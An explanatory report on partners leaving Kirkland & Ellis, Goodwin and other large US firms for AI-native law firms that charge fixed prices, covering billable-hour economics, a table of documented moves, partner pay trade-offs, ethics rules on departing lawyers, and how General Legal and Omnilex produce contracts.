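# Partners leaving Kirkland &amp; Ellis and Goodwin for fixed-price AI law firms

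## What was reported in October 2026 and how large law firms earn their money

An AI law firm is built so that software writes the first draft of work such as a contract, and a lawyer reviews it before it reaches the client. Many of these firms call themselves "AI-native", and many charge a fixed price (also called a flat fee), which is agreed with the client before the work starts and does not depend on the hours spent. The biggest US and international business law firms, often called "Big Law", have traditionally charged for each hour a lawyer works. By autumn 2026, some senior lawyers had left large firms for AI law firms, and the business press had begun to write about their moves as a trend.

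### The Realtid article and its sources

One such report, *Toppjurister lämnar storbyråerna för AI-byråer* ("Top lawyers leave the big firms for AI firms"; Colliander, 2026), appeared on the Swedish business site Realtid on 15 October 2026. Colliander wrote that experienced partners from elite American firms were moving to competitors that charge by the project. According to the article's summary line, partners from Kirkland & Ellis and Goodwin were joining AI firms with fixed prices.

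Colliander names only one person, Leon Johnson, although the article's summary line refers to partners in the plural. Johnson was most recently a partner at Goodwin in San Francisco and before that at Kirkland, so both firms in the summary line come from his career. Nobody in the article went straight from Kirkland to an AI law firm.

Most of the news in the article comes from two pieces published the day before. Colliander credits Reuters with the general claim that large American firms are losing senior lawyers to a new kind of competitor. Reuters is also the source for the figure that a trade directory now lists at least 60 AI-focused law firms, though not all of them use the label "AI-native". The account of Johnson's move comes from Artificial Lawyer, a legal technology news site. Johnson is to be managing partner of the American business of Omnilex, a Zurich company. The passage on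 banks that want lower fees comes from Realtid's own earlier reporting, and the closing part on Sweden draws on several other outlets.

Goodwin's own profile page, *Leon E. Johnson*, confirms Johnson's career, listing him as a partner in its private equity group in San Francisco and a former partner at Kirkland. Colliander gives no outside source for the facts about Omnilex. The $4.5 million that the company raised in a first funding round matches the report in LegalTechTalk's *Swiss startup Omnilex raises €3.8M to streamline legal workflows for lawyers*. But Colliander says the company was founded in 2023, while Stanford CodeX's *Omnilex*, an entry in a university index of legal technology companies, gives 2024.

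Colliander reports that Omnilex has over 150 client organisations, including Swatch Group, Deloitte and Bayer. *Built for businesses that expect more from legal work*, a page on the website of Omnilex's law firm, shows Swatch Group, Bayer, the accounting firm BDO and the machine maker Bystronic, but not Deloitte. Omnilex began as a research tool for lawyers, and Stanford CodeX still lists it as a software business that earns its money from subscriptions. Some or most of the 150 may therefore subscribe to the software without ever having bought legal advice from the firm, and Colliander does not separate the two groups. The American practice that Johnson is to run "does not exist yet", according to *Founding Partner, Lawyer*, Omnilex's advertisement for the practice's first lawyer.

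IIPLA, an association for intellectual property lawyers, provides some support for the plural "partners", at least for Goodwin. It says two other Goodwin partners and an associate founded Antheros, an AI law firm, in 2025.

The count of 60 firms also depends on who qualifies, and Colliander does not name the directory it comes from. It may be Matt Pollins's list, which started with 23 firms and had reached 40 by the time of Legal IT Insider's *AI-native law firm index hits 40 listings*. Pollins told the site that a firm with around 500 lawyers and a history of 50 to 60 years had applied to join. The main test for entry, according to Practice Source's launch announcement, *AI-Native Law Firm Directory Launches*, is whether a business is a regulated legal provider rather than a software seller or a marketplace for lawyers, and Pollins calls the definition far from settled. If Reuters used this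 list, part of its growth from 23 to 60 could be older firms relabelling themselves.

### Kirkland & Ellis and Goodwin

Kirkland & Ellis is the largest law firm in the world by revenue. In 2025 it became the first to pass $10 billion, taking in $10.56 billion, up from $8.8 billion the year before, as Ryan (2026) reported in *Kirkland becomes world’s first $10bn law firm as PEP hits $11m*. (PEP is profit per equity partner, the usual measure of law firm profitability.) Its corporate lawyers, who handle mergers, acquisitions and other company business, are by far its biggest team. In 2024 the firm ranked first in the London Stock Exchange Group's worldwide list of advisers on mergers and acquisitions by deal value, according to The Global Legal Post's *Kirkland’s revenue hits $8.8bn as PEP grows 16%*.

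Goodwin, formally Goodwin Procter, is about a quarter of that size. It had revenue of more than $2.7 billion in 2025 and has a staff of 3,000, including lawyers and business professionals (Goodwin 2026, relaying a Bloomberg Law article). In March 2025 it had about 1,600 lawyers and offices across the United States, Europe and Asia (Goodwin 2025). It serves six industries: healthcare, investment funds, life sciences, private equity, real estate and technology. Many of its clients are young companies and the funds that invest in them. Omnilex's American practice is aiming at much the same market, since Johnson plans to begin with corporate governance, venture capital financings and commercial contracts for start-ups.

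Outsiders know such figures mainly through The American Lawyer, a trade magazine that compiles the Am Law 100, a ranking of the 100 largest US firms, each spring. The ranking covers gross revenue, revenue per lawyer, profits per lawyer and average partner pay, as ABA Journal's *Am Law 100's gross revenue rankings show minor shifts* explains. Law firms are private partnerships with no duty to publish accounts, so the ranking depends heavily on what firms choose to disclose.

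Kirkland has stopped publishing its finances after decades of doing so, and no longer considers it meaningful or necessary, according to Stenlund (2026). *Advokater tjänar mer än kunderna* appeared in Realtid eight days before the article on Johnson and relayed the news from the Financial Times. People close to Kirkland told the Financial Times that the firm's leaders had discussed the step for years. One irritation was the figure for average profit per partner, which the firm believes hides how widely partners' pay varies. Stenlund gives another likely reason, which is that the best-paid partners earn tens of millions of dollars a year, far more than many of their clients. The American Lawyer can still publish estimates, but Kirkland will not comment on them. Freshfields, a British firm, stopped reporting its global results in 2023, and Wachtell in New York and Slaughter and May in London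 do not supply theirs either.

Kirkland's 2025 figures may be the last produced with the firm's cooperation, which would make it harder to measure how AI affects law firms. Even those figures are somewhat uncertain, because the firm declined to confirm them when they came out in March, according to The Global Legal Post's *Kirkland’s revenue jumps 20% to top $10bn*.

### Partners, associates and the billable hour

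A partner is a senior lawyer who leads work for clients. Equity partners own a share of the firm and divide its profits, while other partners draw a salary. An associate is an employed lawyer below partner. The firm charges clients for each hour an associate works (a billable hour) at a rate set for that lawyer, and pays the associate a salary much lower than the fees those hours bring in. The difference becomes partners' profit. Lawyers call the number of associates per partner "leverage". The more associates each partner keeps busy, the more profit each partner takes home.

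Kirkland has about six other lawyers for every equity partner. Nicholl (2026), using The American Lawyer's preliminary figures, gives 595 equity partners and net income of $6.62 billion for 2025, an average of $11.1 million each. The Global Legal Post puts the total headcount at 4,239 lawyers, based on data that the research company Pirical gathers from public sources. Many of the lawyers without equity are partners too. Pirical found that the total partnership grew by 147 people, or 8%, in 2025, which implies roughly 2,000 partners, fewer than one in three of whom share in the profits. "A partner at Kirkland" can therefore mean an owner earning eight figures or a senior employee. The firm has also become less open about who holds the title. It did not announce its record intake of at least 225 new partners in October 2025, and The Global Legal Post's *Kirkland made up ‘at least 225’ partners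 in unannounced promotions round* takes that number from Pirical.

Leverage depends on a supply of work, and partners bring in much of it. Clients often hire a particular lawyer more than the firm, and a partner who leaves may take them along. In an extreme case, almost 30 partners left Weil, Gotshal & Manges between January and mid-September 2026, according to Ryan's *‘Seismic changes’* (2026). Defector's *What Happened To Big Law?* (2026) recounts that the firm, which had 16 offices, hundreds of associates and over $2 billion in yearly revenue, announced on 28 October that it was dissolving. The order of events does not prove that the departures caused the dissolution. Nor does this evidence link it to AI, since the exit that prompted Ryan's count was that of Weil's corporate chief, who left with a team for Cravath, a traditional rival.

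Artificial Lawyer's *The New Model Army Has Arrived* (2025) surveyed the new AI law firms and found that their structures vary, but that in all of them AI does most of the legal work a pyramid of associates would otherwise do. Pierson Ferdinand, which opened in 2024 with 130 lawyers, employs no associates, according to Chambers' *A Spotter’s Guide to the AI Law Firm*. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Native Firms, Built by Private Equity, Will Strain Legacy Model* (2026) defines these firms more by their business model, counting a firm as AI-native if its founders built AI into its service, pricing and workflow from the start.

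Large law firms also use AI, so AI use alone doesn't distinguish the new firms from them. In a Bloomberg Law survey, *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026), all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details of their technology had used AI tools made for legal work in 2025. Goodwin wants to become "AI-native", which it defines as 90% of its staff using AI in their daily work by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *Goodwin Joining BigLaw Firms Embracing AI-Native Trend*. A firm can meet that target while keeping its associates, hourly rates and leverage. Partners' income depends on who does the first draft and what the client pays for it.

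### What happens to the profit when the hours shrink

The figures in this example are invented. Four associates each bill 1,800 hours a year at $900 an hour, so the firm collects 4 × 1,800 × $900 = $6.48 million. Salaries, offices and support for the four cost $2.4 million, which leaves $4.08 million, or 63% of the fees, for the partners. That share is plausible, since Kirkland's net income in 2025 was also 63% of its revenue, although Kirkland's total includes its partners' own billings.

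If AI let the associates do the same work in half the time and nothing else changed, the firm would bill 3,600 hours instead of 7,200 and collect $3.24 million. The associates would still cost $2.4 million, so the partners would be left with $0.84 million, 79% less than before. If hours fell by 63%, nothing would be left for the partners.

"Nothing else changes" carries a lot of weight there. The table gives the same four associates' work with one further change at a time.

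| Case | Hours billed | Fees | Cost of associates | Left for partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 7,200 | $6.48m | $2.40m | $4.08m |
| AI halves the hours | 3,600 | $3.24m | $2.40m | $0.84m |
| Hours halve, and the rate rises to $1,800 | 3,600 | $6.48m | $2.40m | $4.08m |
| Hours halve, and new work fills the free time | 7,200 | $6.48m | $2.40m | $4.08m |
| Hours halve, and two of the four associates go | 3,600 | $3.24m | $1.20m | $2.04m |

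Raising rates can recover the whole loss, but only if clients accept double the price for an hour. New work can also recover it, but the firm must then find twice as many matters for the same people. Cutting staff brings the partners' profit back to half its original level, because each remaining associate is as profitable as before but leverage has fallen: there are fewer associates per partner. A real firm would combine all these responses and would also have to pay for the software, which the table leaves out.

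The example also leaves out the hours that partners bill themselves. Michael Carlinsky, co-managing partner of the litigation firm Quinn Emanuel, billed around 2,100 hours in 2025, according to LawFuel, which puts the firm's top partner rates at more than $2,000 an hour. At $2,000 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, slightly more than the entire surplus from the example's four associates. A firm whose partners do most of the valuable work loses less when associates bill fewer hours.

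So far the large firms' results show no such squeeze. Above the Law (2026) reported that revenue per lawyer rose 8.7% across the Am Law 100 in the ranking published in 2026, and by more than 10% at Kirkland, to $2.547 million. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, citing an annual report on the American legal market, says profits per lawyer have grown nearly 54% since 2019. Legal AI tools became standard at such firms during the same years. Either the tools had not yet cut many billed hours by 2025, or higher rates and new work more than made up for the lost hours. It is impossible to tell which from these totals, and they cover a period before most of the AI law firms had grown to a significant size.

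Under a fixed price, a law firm can profit from the hours AI saves, whereas under hourly billing it cannot charge for them. Suppose the client agrees to pay the old total of $6.48 million for the same work, and AI lets two associates do it at a cost of $1.2 million. Before paying for software, the partners keep $5.28 million, up from $4.08 million before AI. They could cut the price by $1.2 million, or about 19%, and still earn the original $4.08 million. The firm keeps the saving until a competitor or a well-informed client forces the price down. This is the incentive behind offers like those of General Legal, which sells a contract for $500, according to Artificial Lawyer's *How Do AI-Native Law Firms Work?* (2026), and Omnilex, which advertises "No hourly meter, no surprise invoice" on its website, *The business law firm for modern companies*.

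## Which partners moved, how many, and what they give up

Press reports and the firms' announcements document about a dozen moves like Johnson's between 2025 and October 2026. More than half were to one firm, Norm Law in New York. Only two of the lawyers are known to have been partners at Kirkland, and neither is known to have moved directly from Kirkland.

### The two former Kirkland partners

Johnson's move from Kirkland to Goodwin, three years before he left for Omnilex, was an ordinary transfer between two large competitors. Goodwin (2023) announced his arrival in its San Francisco office on 12 September that year. The American Lawyer's *Kirkland Private Equity Departures Continue as Goodwin Picks Up Partner* (2023) presented the move as one in a run of departures from Kirkland's private equity team.

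According to Colliander, Johnson is moving directly from Goodwin to Omnilex. Omnilex charges a fixed price per project. At Goodwin, he specialised in late-stage growth equity (investment in established companies that are still growing fast) and also handled mergers and sales of businesses. At Omnilex he will begin with work for start-ups, so his type of work is changing too.

The other former Kirkland partner is John Budetti, who sets up private investment funds and was also a partner at Paul Hastings, another large US firm. Legaltech News' *Former Kirkland, Paul Hastings Partner John Budetti Joins Hybrid Firm Norm Law* (2026) reported on 14 July that he was joining Norm Law as partner and co-head of global private capital funds. Chowdhry (2026), in *Norm Law Adds John Budetti As Partner And Co-Head*, says he has about 20 years of experience at Kirkland and other leading firms, but does not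 say in what order he worked at them. Budetti is therefore the only mover who might have gone straight from Kirkland to an AI law firm, though nothing confirms that he did.

Norm Law's prices are also harder to classify than Omnilex's. Its founder, John Nay, said it charges by outcome and value, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Sidley Leader Embraces ‘Future,’ Joining AI Law Firm* (2026). Chowdhry says the firm prices on outcomes "rather than relying exclusively on hourly billing", so it may still bill some work by the hour. A fee based on outcomes can be fixed, but it can also depend on whether a deal closes, in which case the client does not know the total when the work starts.

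### Norm Law's other recruits

Norm Law, the law firm attached to the software company Norm Ai, opened in November 2025 and mainly serves financial clients. Its best-known recruit, Mike Schmidtberger, chaired the executive committee of Sidley Austin, a firm with more than 2,100 lawyers, from 2018 to spring 2025. Sidley requires its chair to step aside after turning 65, but Schmidtberger stayed on as a partner until he retired in December 2025. He became chairman of Norm Law the next month. He told Bloomberg Law that a visit to Norm Ai had changed his mind about what to do with his "post-Sidley time", so he already expected to leave Sidley.

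Norm Law (2026) announced two more partners on the same day, 22 January. David Sorin, formerly of Brown Rudnick, became head of private equity and venture capital. Mike Rupe, formerly of Cadwalader, Wickersham & Taft, took charge of private credit and business development.

More partners joined Norm Law in spring. Bill Mone, most recently at Ropes & Gray, became head of private equity. Artificial Lawyer's *NewMod Norm Law Hires Ex-Ropes & Gray Partner Bill Mone* called it unusual for a new firm of this kind to hire very experienced New York partners, since many others stick to routine contract review. Monterose (2026), in *Norm Law Taps Ex-Sidley Partner To Lead Real Estate Team*, reported on 21 April that Sidley's former global head of real estate was joining as a partner.

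In May, Norm Law set up a practice for start-ups and their investors, co-headed by Sam Lipson and Justin Rattigan. Lipson had most recently been a partner at Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Norm Law*. Rattigan came from a client, the investment firm Bain Capital Ventures, where he had been general counsel (the head of the legal department).

Perez (2026) reported in *Ex-Safehold Deputy GC, Former Sidley Attys Join Norm Law* that a former Sidley partner became Norm Law's head of tax in July. The firm announced two real estate partners at the same time. It later took on Ben Nager, Shelley Azizi and Jack McCann, who brought an established practice in the securities rules of the 50 states, according to Pulse 2.0's *Norm Law Adds Ben Nager, Shelley Azizi, And Jack McCann*.

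At least three of these recruits had been partners at Sidley, and part of Schmidtberger's job is to find new lawyers. Personal ties may explain why the former Sidley partners joined Norm Law just as well as its technology does.

### Partners who founded their own firms

Goodwin partners Sabrina Poulos and Kristin Havranek founded Antheros in 2025 with an associate, Stephanie Dusaban Gonzales. The two partners specialise in patents for young life sciences companies. All three founders had earlier worked at another large firm, Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, where Poulos was also a partner. IIPLA puts their team at about a dozen people. Antheros offers subscriptions, which fix the client's cost for a period instead of for a single piece of work.

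Christopher Kercher, who founded Quinn Emanuel's AI and data analytics group, left the firm in August 2026 after 17 years. His new firm, Kercher Law, handles high-stakes litigation in Manhattan. According to LawFuel's *Quinn Emanuel’s “AI evangelist” quits to build the anti-pyramid law firm* (2026), he reasons that once machines can do much of the routine production, a firm no longer needs many junior associates working under a few partners. His move is good evidence that a senior lawyer will leave a very profitable firm to work this way, but it isn't good evidence that he prefers fixed prices.

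Wim Dejonghe, the former global senior partner of Allen & Overy in London, co-founded Falcon with a former Freshfields lawyer and others. He had stopped leading Allen & Overy more than two years earlier, by the time it merged with the American firm Shearman & Sterling in 2024. Peacock (2026) reported in *‘The death of the billable hour’* on 2 October that Falcon plans to charge €1,000 a month to review six contracts, or about €167 each.

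The typical founder is younger than these four and was never a partner at a large firm. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Native Firms Are Luring Frustrated Lawyers Away From Big Law* gives several examples. Logan Brown, 30, was an associate at Cooley before launching Soxton AI. JP Mohler, 36, was an associate at WilmerHale and Cooley before he co-founded General Legal. The two founders of Talairis Law Group began at Perkins Coie and then spent years in the legal departments of technology companies. Moritz, a San Francisco firm that quotes fixed fees, has hired lawyers from Goodwin, but Bloomberg Law does not give their rank.

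### Thirteen partners, three of whom fit the headline

The table lists the movers who had been partners at a large law firm.

| Date | Lawyer | Old firm | New firm and role | Straight from the old firm? | How the new firm charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Sabrina Poulos and Kristin Havranek | Goodwin | Antheros, founders | Probably | Subscription |
| January 2026 | Mike Schmidtberger | Sidley | Norm Law, chairman and head of investment funds | No, he had retired | Outcome and value |
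| January 2026 | David Sorin | Brown Rudnick | Norm Law, head of private equity and venture capital | Unclear | Outcome and value |
| January 2026 | Mike Rupe | Cadwalader | Norm Law, head of private credit | Unclear | Outcome and value |
| April 2026 | Bill Mone | Ropes & Gray | Norm Law, head of private equity | Probably | Outcome and value |
| April 2026 | Former global head of real estate | Sidley | Norm Law, head of real estate | Unclear | Outcome and value |
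| May 2026 | Sam Lipson | Pillsbury | Norm Law, co-head of venture capital | Probably | Outcome and value |
| July 2026 | John Budetti | Kirkland and Paul Hastings | Norm Law, co-head of private capital funds | Unclear | Outcome and value |
| July 2026 | Former tax partner | Sidley | Norm Law, head of tax | Unclear | Outcome and value |
| August 2026 | Christopher Kercher | Quinn Emanuel | Kercher Law, founder | Yes | Unknown |
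| October 2026 | Wim Dejonghe | Allen & Overy | Falcon, co-founder | Unclear, no longer its head | Flat monthly fee |
| October 2026 | Leon Johnson | Goodwin | Omnilex, managing partner for the US | Yes | Fixed price per project |

That makes 13 people, eight of them at Norm Law. Six went directly to an AI law firm, or probably did. Four work at a firm that clearly charges a fixed price or a subscription. Only Johnson, Poulos and Havranek, all from Goodwin, meet both conditions. The summary line on Colliander's article, about partners from Kirkland and Goodwin joining AI firms with fixed prices, is therefore accurate for Goodwin, but accurate for Kirkland only if a job that ended in 2023 counts.

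The list is surely incomplete. AI law firms publicise the hiring of a famous partner because it reassures clients and investors, but a little-known partner can join a small firm without any announcement. Even if the true number were several times higher, it would be small compared with the number of partners large firms routinely gain and lose. Kirkland promoted at least 196 lawyers to partner in October 2026 (Peacock, 2026, *Kirkland makes up 196 partners in silent promotions round*), 15 times as many partners as the whole table contains. Weil, which announced its dissolution in October, lost almost 30 partners in less than nine months, more than twice as many as all the AI law firms in the table gained in nearly two years.

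### The Firm Prospects figures measure something else

The most complete data on lawyers' moves comes from Firm Prospects, a company that tracks legal careers. It recorded 15,988 moves into and out of the 200 largest US firms in the first half of 2026. LawFuel's *Harvey Comes Calling As BigLaw Associates Trade the Billable Hour* (2026) reports that 8,804 of these were from one firm to another and 46, or about 0.3%, were to AI companies.

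Forty of these 46 people went to AI companies rather than law firms. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, hired 22 of them, and its competitor Legora hired five. Anthropic hired eight and OpenAI hired five. Fifteen of the 46 became "legal engineers", who turn legal work into software, and the rest went into research, sales and strategy. The title of Law360's article, *BigLaw Talent Flows To AI Firms, Often Beyond Legal*, describes the same pattern. Lawyers who join Harvey build and sell a product that large firms buy, rather than competing with those firms for clients as lawyers who join Omnilex do.

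Forty of the 46 had been associates, one had been counsel (a senior rank outside the partnership), and five had held partner-level titles.

AI law firms may employ some of the remaining six, but six is too few to cover all their hires. Norm Law alone announced six former large-firm partners between January and May, and it had also hired senior associates. Moritz and General Legal were recruiting from large firms too. A few of these people may have left their old firms before January, as Schmidtberger did, which would put them outside the period. Still, the most likely explanation is that Firm Prospects counts a move to an AI law firm as one of the thousands of moves between law firms. If so, the 46 should not be used as a count of lawyers leaving for AI law firms, because it includes people who stopped practising law and leaves out most of those who joined AI law firms.

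Adam Braveman, who runs Firm Prospects, advised law firm leaders to watch the AI industry's "growing appetite for legal talent". The figures support that advice for associates and software companies, but they include only five partner-level moves in six months, which is little sign of a partner exodus.

### More firms, most of them small

Counts of firms look more dramatic than counts of people. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law described Norm Law as one of a handful of AI law firms. By October, Reuters was citing a directory with at least 60 entries. The directory appears to continue Matt Pollins's list, which had earlier reached 40, but nobody has shown that they are the same list, and directories with different inclusion criteria can give different totals on the same day.

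Some of the growth is real. Two lawyers at Holland & Knight (2026), a large US firm, said in May that they were advising about ten AI-native firms that were preparing to launch. But part of the growth probably comes from firms using the AI-native label loosely. Casey Flaherty, who researches companies' spending on lawyers, called the term "wildly overused" in Law360's *Legal Ops Teams Grapple With Slew Of 'AI Native' Firms*. Flaherty thinks these firms have some merit, but that most are nowhere near delivering on the hype.

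The size of the AI law firms matters more than their number. General Legal has 14 full-time lawyers. Norm Law and its software affiliate together had just over 40 lawyers and legal engineers in April. If 60 firms had 14 lawyers each, they would employ 840 lawyers, about a fifth of Kirkland's headcount. One large firm, such as Pierson Ferdinand, which opened with 130 lawyers, would change that total substantially. The estimate is rough because it assumes every firm is General Legal's size, but it shows why a directory of these firms can double in length without large firms losing a noticeable share of their lawyers.

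### What a partner gives up in pay

An equity partner who leaves gives up a share of the firm's yearly profit, which at Kirkland averaged $11.1 million in 2025. Most of Kirkland's partners are on a salary and would give up far less. None of the movers' pay is public, so it isn't known whether Johnson or Mone took a pay cut, or how large it was if they did.

AI law firms can hardly match the top of that scale from their fees. General Legal's total revenue is running at $2 million a year, which Bloomberg Law pointed out is less than a fifth of the average Kirkland equity partner's profit. Such firms can instead offer shares that might one day be worth a lot, and use investors' money to pay salaries in the meantime. All of General Legal's full-time lawyers receive shares.

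A partner at a large law firm receives a share of the profit each year, but normally cannot sell that stake and loses the income on leaving. Shares in a start-up usually pay nothing for years. Their owner may later be able to sell them for many times their original value, but they may also end up worthless.

An example with invented figures shows how much a partner's equity must be worth to make up for lower pay. Suppose a partner earns $2 million a year at a large firm, and an AI law firm offers $500,000 a year and a 2% stake in the affiliated software company. After four years, the partner has given up 4 × $1.5 million = $6 million in pay. For the 2% stake to be worth $6 million, the company must be worth $300 million.

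New investors receive new shares, which shrink everyone else's percentage. If a partner's stake falls from 2% to 1%, the company must be worth $600 million for the partner to break even. If there is also an even chance that the shares end up worthless, then to break even on average, the partner needs the company to be worth $1.2 billion if it succeeds. Norm Ai reached that valuation in its latest funding round, according to Chowdhry, but it is unclear whether Norm Law's partners hold shares in Norm Ai.

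For an average equity partner at Kirkland, accepting the same offer would cost 4 × $10.6 million = $42.4 million over four years. With a final stake of 1% and an even chance of failure, the partner would break even only if the company were worth almost $8.5 billion when it succeeded. Mohler has said that he is aiming for a value of $10 billion to $100 billion, and that General Legal will be the world's biggest law firm in ten years. A Kirkland partner would have to believe something close to that for the move to make financial sense.

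A partner who has already retired gives up no salary or profit share, so even a small stake is a gain. Differences in what people give up may help explain why retired leaders, founders of small practices and young associates are easy to find among those who moved, while nobody has documented an equity partner leaving Kirkland at the height of their earnings.

### Terms for a founding partner at Omnilex

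Omnilex's advertisement for the first lawyer in its American practice told applicants, "This is not a job. We are not hiring you." Instead, the lawyer would own the new law firm outright, under their own California licence. The lawyer and Omnilex would also found a management services organisation (MSO), in which both would hold shares. The MSO would provide the law firm with technology and administration for a fee.

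The founding lawyer would thus have two sources of income. One is whatever the law firm has left after paying the MSO and its other costs. The other is the value of the shares in the MSO. Both companies start with nothing, and Omnilex promised no salary. It wanted someone who already had clients, and it warned that there would be "no brand, no precedent bank, no support staff on day one". (A precedent bank is a firm's stock of earlier documents, which its lawyers reuse.)

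Johnson's new title and San Francisco base fit this advertisement, but he may not have accepted its terms. A well-known partner may have negotiated a guaranteed income. If he accepted the advertised terms, he left an established position at Goodwin for one where his income depends on how many clients he can bring.

### Reasons other than money

Schmidtberger told Reuters that the job was a chance to "help build the law firm of the future from the ground up." Budetti told Norm Law's audience that he had looked hard at what others were building before he chose. Each was promoting a new employer, so these remarks should carry little weight on their own.

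Sam Shaddox of Talairis told Bloomberg Law that lawyers at large firms who want to use AI are "chafing at the slow pace of firm adoption". Mohler said that General Legal could recruit mid-level associates partly because the path to partnership gives them little control and takes years to reward them. Both men compete with large firms for staff, which biases what they say. But Mohler's point about the delay would hold without AI, because associates have always had to work for years before learning whether they will be promoted.

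Junior lawyers learn by doing routine work that software now does. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) reports that AI is eliminating some of these entry-level tasks and changing the path to partnership. If large firms need fewer associates, each associate might face less competition for promotion later, or the firms might appoint fewer partners.

Kirkland named 228 new partners in 2025 and at least 196 in 2026, a fall of 14%, according to Peacock, who used data from Pirical. But it named only 200 in 2024, so 2025 looks like the exception. Kirkland was still naming many new partners in October 2026, though becoming an equity partner is harder. An associate who cares about profit may reasonably compare a small but immediate stake in a start-up with a distant chance of equity partnership.

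Shorter hours are a weaker motive than one might expect. A lawyer who charges a fixed price doesn't need to bill 2,000 hours a year, but someone still has to win clients, recruit staff and check the work. Schmidtberger took on winning clients and recruiting as well as client work. Poulos's statement that AI gives Antheros's lawyers time to think about a client's whole patent portfolio is about more interesting work, not shorter hours.

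Starting a firm has also become easier. LawFuel, citing Business Insider, reports that Kercher began planning his in a queue at Walt Disney World and used Anthropic's Claude on his phone for arrangements that normally take months. This weakens one reason for partners to stay at large firms, which provide an office, accounts and administration. It also weakens Omnilex's offer, because much of what an MSO sells is help with the same tasks.

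Partners who move also hand over their knowledge. AI law firms try to store in software the expertise that used to leave with the lawyer. Holland & Knight's Mr Porte described the idea as getting corporate lawyers in "on the ground floor to construct and train the model". Founders receive shares in the result, but partners who stay may have to hand over their knowledge too, since large firms are also racing to build it into AI tools, according to a Stanford source quoted by Axios.

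### Why partners can take their clients with them

American law firms cannot temporarily forbid departing lawyers to work for a competitor, as employers in many other industries can with managers. Rule 5.6 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the states have adopted in various versions, bars lawyers from making partnership or employment agreements that restrict a lawyer's right to practise after leaving.

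The rule exists mainly to protect clients, who may choose their lawyer and dismiss one at any time. If Goodwin could ban Johnson from practising for a year, his clients would lose the lawyer they had picked without having agreed to the ban. So when a partner leaves, each client decides whether to follow the partner, stay with the firm or go elsewhere.

The rule has an exception for retirement benefits. A firm may stop paying them to a retired partner who returns to practice, so a retiree who joins an AI law firm could in principle lose their pension.

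Firms have also tried to make leaving expensive instead of forbidding it, and courts disagree about when this is allowed. In *Cohen v. Lord, Day & Lord* (1989), New York's highest court refused to enforce a clause that took earned fees away from a partner who left to compete. In *Howard v. Babcock* (1993), California's Supreme Court allowed a firm to charge departing partners a reasonable amount for competing with it. Johnson practises in California, where a firm can therefore charge a partner who leaves to compete but cannot prevent the departure.

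This freedom is essential for an AI law firm without a reputation. Omnilex needed a lawyer to bring in its first clients, so it asked for one whom clients would hire rather than the firm's "letterhead". Norm Law has benefited similarly from Rattigan, whose former employer, Bain Capital Ventures, expects to keep working with him.

Partners may have the right to take clients with them, but the clients may not follow. A private equity fund that is buying a large company may need dozens of lawyers within days, including specialists in tax, competition and employment. A partner who joins a new firm alone cannot provide them, even with software that drafts documents. This may be one reason Johnson is beginning with start-ups and Norm Law has hired a tax partner and a real estate team to work alongside its fund lawyers.

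The same rule applies to AI law firms. Omnilex cannot stop its founding partner from leaving with every client of the American practice, but it can keep the software and whatever the partner's cases have added to it. Omnilex presents this to applicants as an advantage: "Every matter you solve becomes a service that outlives it".

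## How an AI law firm produces a piece of work

Colliander says Leon Johnson will review and sign AI-prepared work at Omnilex. Most AI law firms describe their method similarly, but they differ in how much of the AI's work a lawyer reads and whether the client speaks to that lawyer.

### One contract at General Legal

Suppose a small software company wants to sell to a large retailer, and the retailer sends its standard master services agreement (MSA), a contract that sets the general terms for all later work between two companies. This example follows the steps that JP Mohler, General Legal's co-founder, described to Artificial Lawyer in March 2026.

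The software company uploads the MSA to its private channel in Slack, a workplace messaging app. General Legal's software reads the contract before any lawyer does and picks a lawyer whose specialism fits it. The software also gathers what the firm knows about the client, including notes from a 15-minute call that a lawyer holds before the firm marks up anything. According to Mohler's post in Product Hunt's *General Legal*, this information also includes the client's earlier deals and preferences. The software analyses the client's messages for signs of how the client feels about the deal. Finally, it marks up the text, proposing deletions and new wording, and writes notes for the lawyer.

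Suppose the retailer's draft makes the software company liable for any loss, without limit. The client's earlier contracts capped its liability at one year's fees, so the law firm's software strikes the clause and proposes the same cap. The lawyer has to decide whether that is wise. A client desperate to win this retailer may prefer to offer a higher cap straight away rather than spend two weeks arguing.

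A General Legal lawyer looks at every document before it goes back to the client. In March, the lawyer might change a quarter or a half of the software's edits and add a few more, Mohler said. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that backed the firm, says the firm guarantees each "turn", or round of edits, within three hours and typically takes one.

The retailer's lawyers then send back their own changes, and the cycle repeats until both sides sign. General Legal stays on the contract through every round and can join a call with the other side, according to Artificial Lawyer's *NewMod General Legal Hits $11.5m Funding in 3 Months* (2026). Mohler has noticed that when General Legal returns a draft in an hour, lawyers who had taken two weeks over it often answer within days.

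A different General Legal lawyer may handle the next turn. The firm sends work to whoever is available, which lets its lawyers stop at 5 pm, and relies on software to pass on the history of the negotiation. If the first lawyer conceded a point on a call and nobody recorded it, the second may not find out. Lawyers at traditional firms run the same risk when they cover for each other, but handovers are routine at General Legal.

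Mohler expected the lawyer's part to shrink to a few minutes per turn within six to nine months, or by the end of 2026. He compared the lawyer's future role to that of a partner reviewing the work of their best associate. But nobody can read a 30-page contract properly in a few minutes, so the lawyer would be checking the software's edits and notes, and would probably miss a bad clause that the software had left alone.

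Ryan Walker, General Legal's chief executive, told the podcast LawNext that AI can now automate 95% of routine legal work. The firm has also set up a server through which a client's AI agent can contact it directly, so a contract could arrive without anyone at the client sending it. By the time of the LawNext episode, the firm had about 400 clients, up from about 115 at the end of March. Stanford CodeX's index entry *General Legal*, last reviewed in June, lists the firm as no longer active "as an independent vendor". No report of a closure or sale supports that, and the label may only reflect that General Legal sells legal work rather than software.

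### How Omnilex went from research tool to law firm

Omnilex, founded in 2023 or 2024, began by selling research software to lawyers. Colliander dates Omnilex's first funding round to November 2025. The company says it first built the product for 8,000 lawyers and modelled its "reasoning engine" on how they work. It then began offering legal work itself, using a system it calls the Omnilex Mind, which its own lawyers supervise. Its planned next step is Johnson's American practice for start-ups.

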